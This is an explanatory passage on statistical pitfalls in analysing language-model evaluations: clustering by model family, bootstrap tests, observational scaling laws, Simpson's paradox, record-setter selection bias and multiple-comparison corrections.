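Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) found that a model with effects for language families fitted its data far better than one that treated languages as independent. AI studies often assume independence. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a study of research that evaluates language models, used standard errors that allow for unequal noise but not for repeated evaluations of the same model. The paper acknowledges this and treats its intervals as approximate.

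A clustered standard error allows for any pattern of correlation within families. Apart from a small-sample factor, it is

√[Σ_g (Σ_i (x_i − x̄)r_i)²] / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

where the inner sum runs over the models in family g. Related errors add up in the inner sum, while independent ones partly cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the method as a "sliding scale" between counting each cluster as one observation and counting every observation separately. The test uses the number of families minus one as its degrees of freedom, so with five families the critical t-value is 2.78.

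This formula works well only with many families of similar size. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, one cluster held half the sample, and tests at the 5 percent level rejected true hypotheses almost half the time, even with 201 clusters. A leaderboard dominated by variants of one popular model would have the same problem. If only one family has the property of interest, such as training mainly on code, the standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more. A safer choice is the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one whole family at a time:

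√[(G − 1)/G × Σ(b_g − b)²]

Here G is the number of families, b the full slope and b_g the slope without family g.

Another option is to give each family its own intercept. This removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers all of a family's models equally, so the slope comes only from comparisons within families. The regression then can't estimate the effect of a property that is constant within each family. A family's errors may still be correlated, for instance if better data helps its large models more than its small ones. MacKinnon and colleagues therefore advise using clustered standard errors as well.

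With few families, they recommend the wild cluster bootstrap:

1. Fit the regression with the slope fixed at zero and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each family. On tails, reverse the sign of all its residuals.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values, run the full regression on the new outcomes, and record the slope divided by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these ratios at least as far from zero as the real one.

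With five model families, a bootstrap that randomly flips the sign of each family's residuals has only 32 possible sign patterns. The original pattern and its exact opposite always give equally extreme test statistics, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, and no result can be significant at the 5 percent level. Drawing each family's multiplier from six values instead of two gives 7,776 patterns. If only one family has the property of interest, the bootstrap almost never gives a significant result. This is arguably correct, because the data cannot separate the effect of that property from the effect of everything else about the family.

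Analysts also have to decide what counts as a family. Llama 2 and Llama 3 could count as one family or two, and so could a base model and its chat version. Defining clusters too narrowly produces false positives, and defining them very broadly leaves too few, so a cautious rule is to choose the level that gives the largest standard error. Models from different families may also be related because they appeared in the same year. Habibnia and Gendron simulated meta-regressions with differences between both places and years, and found that methods allowing for only one of the two performed worst.

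### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used differences between families instead of trying to avoid them. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 public base models in 21 families. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation and the first three about 97 percent. For a model in family f, they proposed

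capability = θ_f·log(compute) + ν_f

so that each family has its own slope and intercept. Within families, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9.

The families average fewer than four models each. Three points from two unrelated variables fit a rising line with R² above 0.9 about 10 percent of the time, and four points do so about 3 percent of the time. One such line is weak evidence of a relationship, but agreement across many families is good evidence. The individual slopes are still imprecise, and errors in the benchmarks affect all of them.

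Ruan and colleagues then used capability to predict performance on other tasks, with one curve for all model families. They fitted it to 47 models trained with less compute and tested it on 30 trained with more. On four tasks where performance had seemed to jump suddenly with scale, capability predicted the larger models' performance much better than compute did. They published their fitted curves in May 2024. By September they had checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were again accurate.

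Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, keep the separate intercepts but give all families the same slopes, so one small model is enough to place a new family on the curve. They tested each family in turn, with only its smallest model in the training data. The errors were often lower than those of earlier methods. For some benchmarks, a common intercept worked about as well as separate ones. They counted base and chat versions as separate families but sensibly never trained on one while testing on the other.

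*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison. Its more elaborate model predicted about as well as Sloth and slightly worse than a plain regression on compute with family intercepts.

Model families do not always share a slope. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Their error follows a power law in model size in all five families tested, but doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 (an exponent of 0.40) and by 0.93 in Ministral-3 (an exponent of 0.10). A single slope would fit neither family, and its value would depend on which families had the most models.

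Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the observational approach on 19 reasoning subtasks. For each subtask, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relation to the lowest 80 percent of scores, and predicted the remaining scores. The table gives the mean squared errors, and its last column leaves out the subtask with the largest errors.

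| Predictor | All 19 subtasks | Without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Kearns's own model | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Kearns argues that the main component in the observational law is largely a stand-in for model size. It must contain more than that, because the law predicted better than size did on every subtask. The advantage of Kearns's own model is much less certain, since 70 percent of it comes from one subtask. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference, from a test that treats the two sets of errors as independent samples. Comparing the methods subtask by subtask is more sensitive and gives about 0.18, which is still not significant.

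### Trends that reverse within groups

Pooling families can even reverse a trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The pooled slope is a weighted average,

w × (slope within groups) + (1 − w) × (slope between group averages)

where w is the share of the predictor's variance that lies within groups. If the slope is −1 within groups and +1 between them, and w is 0.3, the pooled slope is +0.4.

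Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this among about 150 image classifiers. Contest entrants had to predict each classifier's accuracy on new images. Martin and Mahoney compared the test accuracies with the average weight-matrix exponent κ, which is supposed to be smaller in better models, and with the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. The table shows results for the second of the contest's two tasks. Models in a group have the same number of layers and differ only in their training settings. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1.

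| Group | τ between κ and accuracy | τ between log eigenvalue and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 layers, first group | −0.87 | 0.47 |
| 10 layers, second group | −0.67 | 0.60 |
| 13 layers | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| Trend across all models | Rising | Falling |

Within every group, κ falls as accuracy rises, as the theory predicts, but κ rises with accuracy when all the models are pooled. Depth is related to both accuracy and the fitted exponent, which also depends on the shape of the weight matrices. The −0.25 in one group could easily be chance, and the settings listed for the group with −0.87 allow only six models. In the contest's first task, κ fell as accuracy rose, both within groups and overall.

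Multiplying κ by the log eigenvalue in each layer removes the paradox in the second task, and Martin and Mahoney think this explains why the product had worked well in earlier studies. The first task gives less support. τ for the product is between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups, and in the sixth it is 0.70, which is opposite to the predicted direction.

Both slopes are valid: the slope between groups is the one needed to choose between architectures, and the slope within groups is the one needed to tune the training of a single architecture. Including family-specific intercepts in the regression gives the slope within groups.

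### Record-setters and lucky errors

METR fits the trend only to record-setting AIs, which tends to select models whose measured horizons are too high by chance. Suppose five models are equally good and each log horizon has an independent standard error of 0.35. The highest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model's horizon is overestimated by a factor of e^(1.16 × 0.35), or about 1.5. With a standard error of 0.62, typical of the newest AIs, the factor is about 2. Errors common to all five models do not affect which one ranks highest, so if half of the error variance is shared, the factor of 1.5 falls to 1.33.

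The bias is smaller when one model really is far ahead. But if horizons double every four months, models released a month apart differ by only 0.17 in log horizon, half the typical standard error, so chance can easily determine which of them holds the record.

This bias affects the slope only if the number of close rivals or the size of the errors changes over time. The table shows the measured doubling time when the bias grows steadily over the period.

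| Change over the period | True doubling time 4 months, over 2 years | True doubling time 7 months, over 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| From one candidate per record to five, standard error 0.35 | 3.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Standard error from 0.35 to 0.62, five candidates throughout | 3.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Both | 3.4 months | 6.4 months |

The remedy is to choose the models independently of the errors that will enter the regression. An analyst could use each developer's main release, whatever its score, or pick the record-holders on half of the task families and estimate their horizons on the other half. The second option makes each horizon estimate noisier because it uses fewer tasks.

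### Many possible regressions

With five fitted parameters, three data properties and three fitting ranges, a researcher can run 45 regressions. If the regressions were independent and there were no real relations, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5 percent level would be 90 percent. They overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5 percent. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by 45. A correlation then has to exceed 0.67 to be significant with 20 datasets, or 0.99 with five.

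In *Controlling the risk of spurious findings from meta-regression* (2004), Higgins and Thompson found in simulations that standard methods gave too many false positives when there were few studies, real differences between them and many candidate predictors. Methods that assumed no real differences between studies did especially badly. They recommended a permutation test before anyone claims a relation. To allow for a search through 45 regressions, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the datasets, reruns all 45 regressions after each shuffle and records the largest t-value. The largest t-value from the real data must be unusually high compared with these. Unlike dividing the significance threshold by 45, this accounts for the overlap between the regressions.

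The count of analyses should include unpublished ones, such as fits over other ranges of scale. Martin and Mahoney proposed the plain average of κ as a measure of model quality after a preliminary analysis of the contest data, so its success on that data should be confirmed on other data.

Placebo regressions can measure the false-positive rate of a whole procedure. The analyst replaces the real data property with random numbers, using one number per family if the real property is constant within families, and repeats the entire analysis many times, including any choice of fitting range. A sound procedure finds a significant slope about 5 percent of the time. MacKinnon and colleagues report that on American survey data, tests that ignored correlation within states found nonsense predictors significant much more often than 5 percent of the time.

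A researcher can avoid most of these problems by writing an analysis plan before fitting anything. The plan should specify the data property, the parameter to test, the range of scales and the reference size for coefficients such as A. It should also specify which runs to exclude, which models form a family and which test to use. Ruan and colleagues did part of this by publishing their fitted curves before the new models appeared. A plan cannot make five datasets informative or correct a bad training recipe. Any relation the researcher notices only afterwards needs a test on new datasets.
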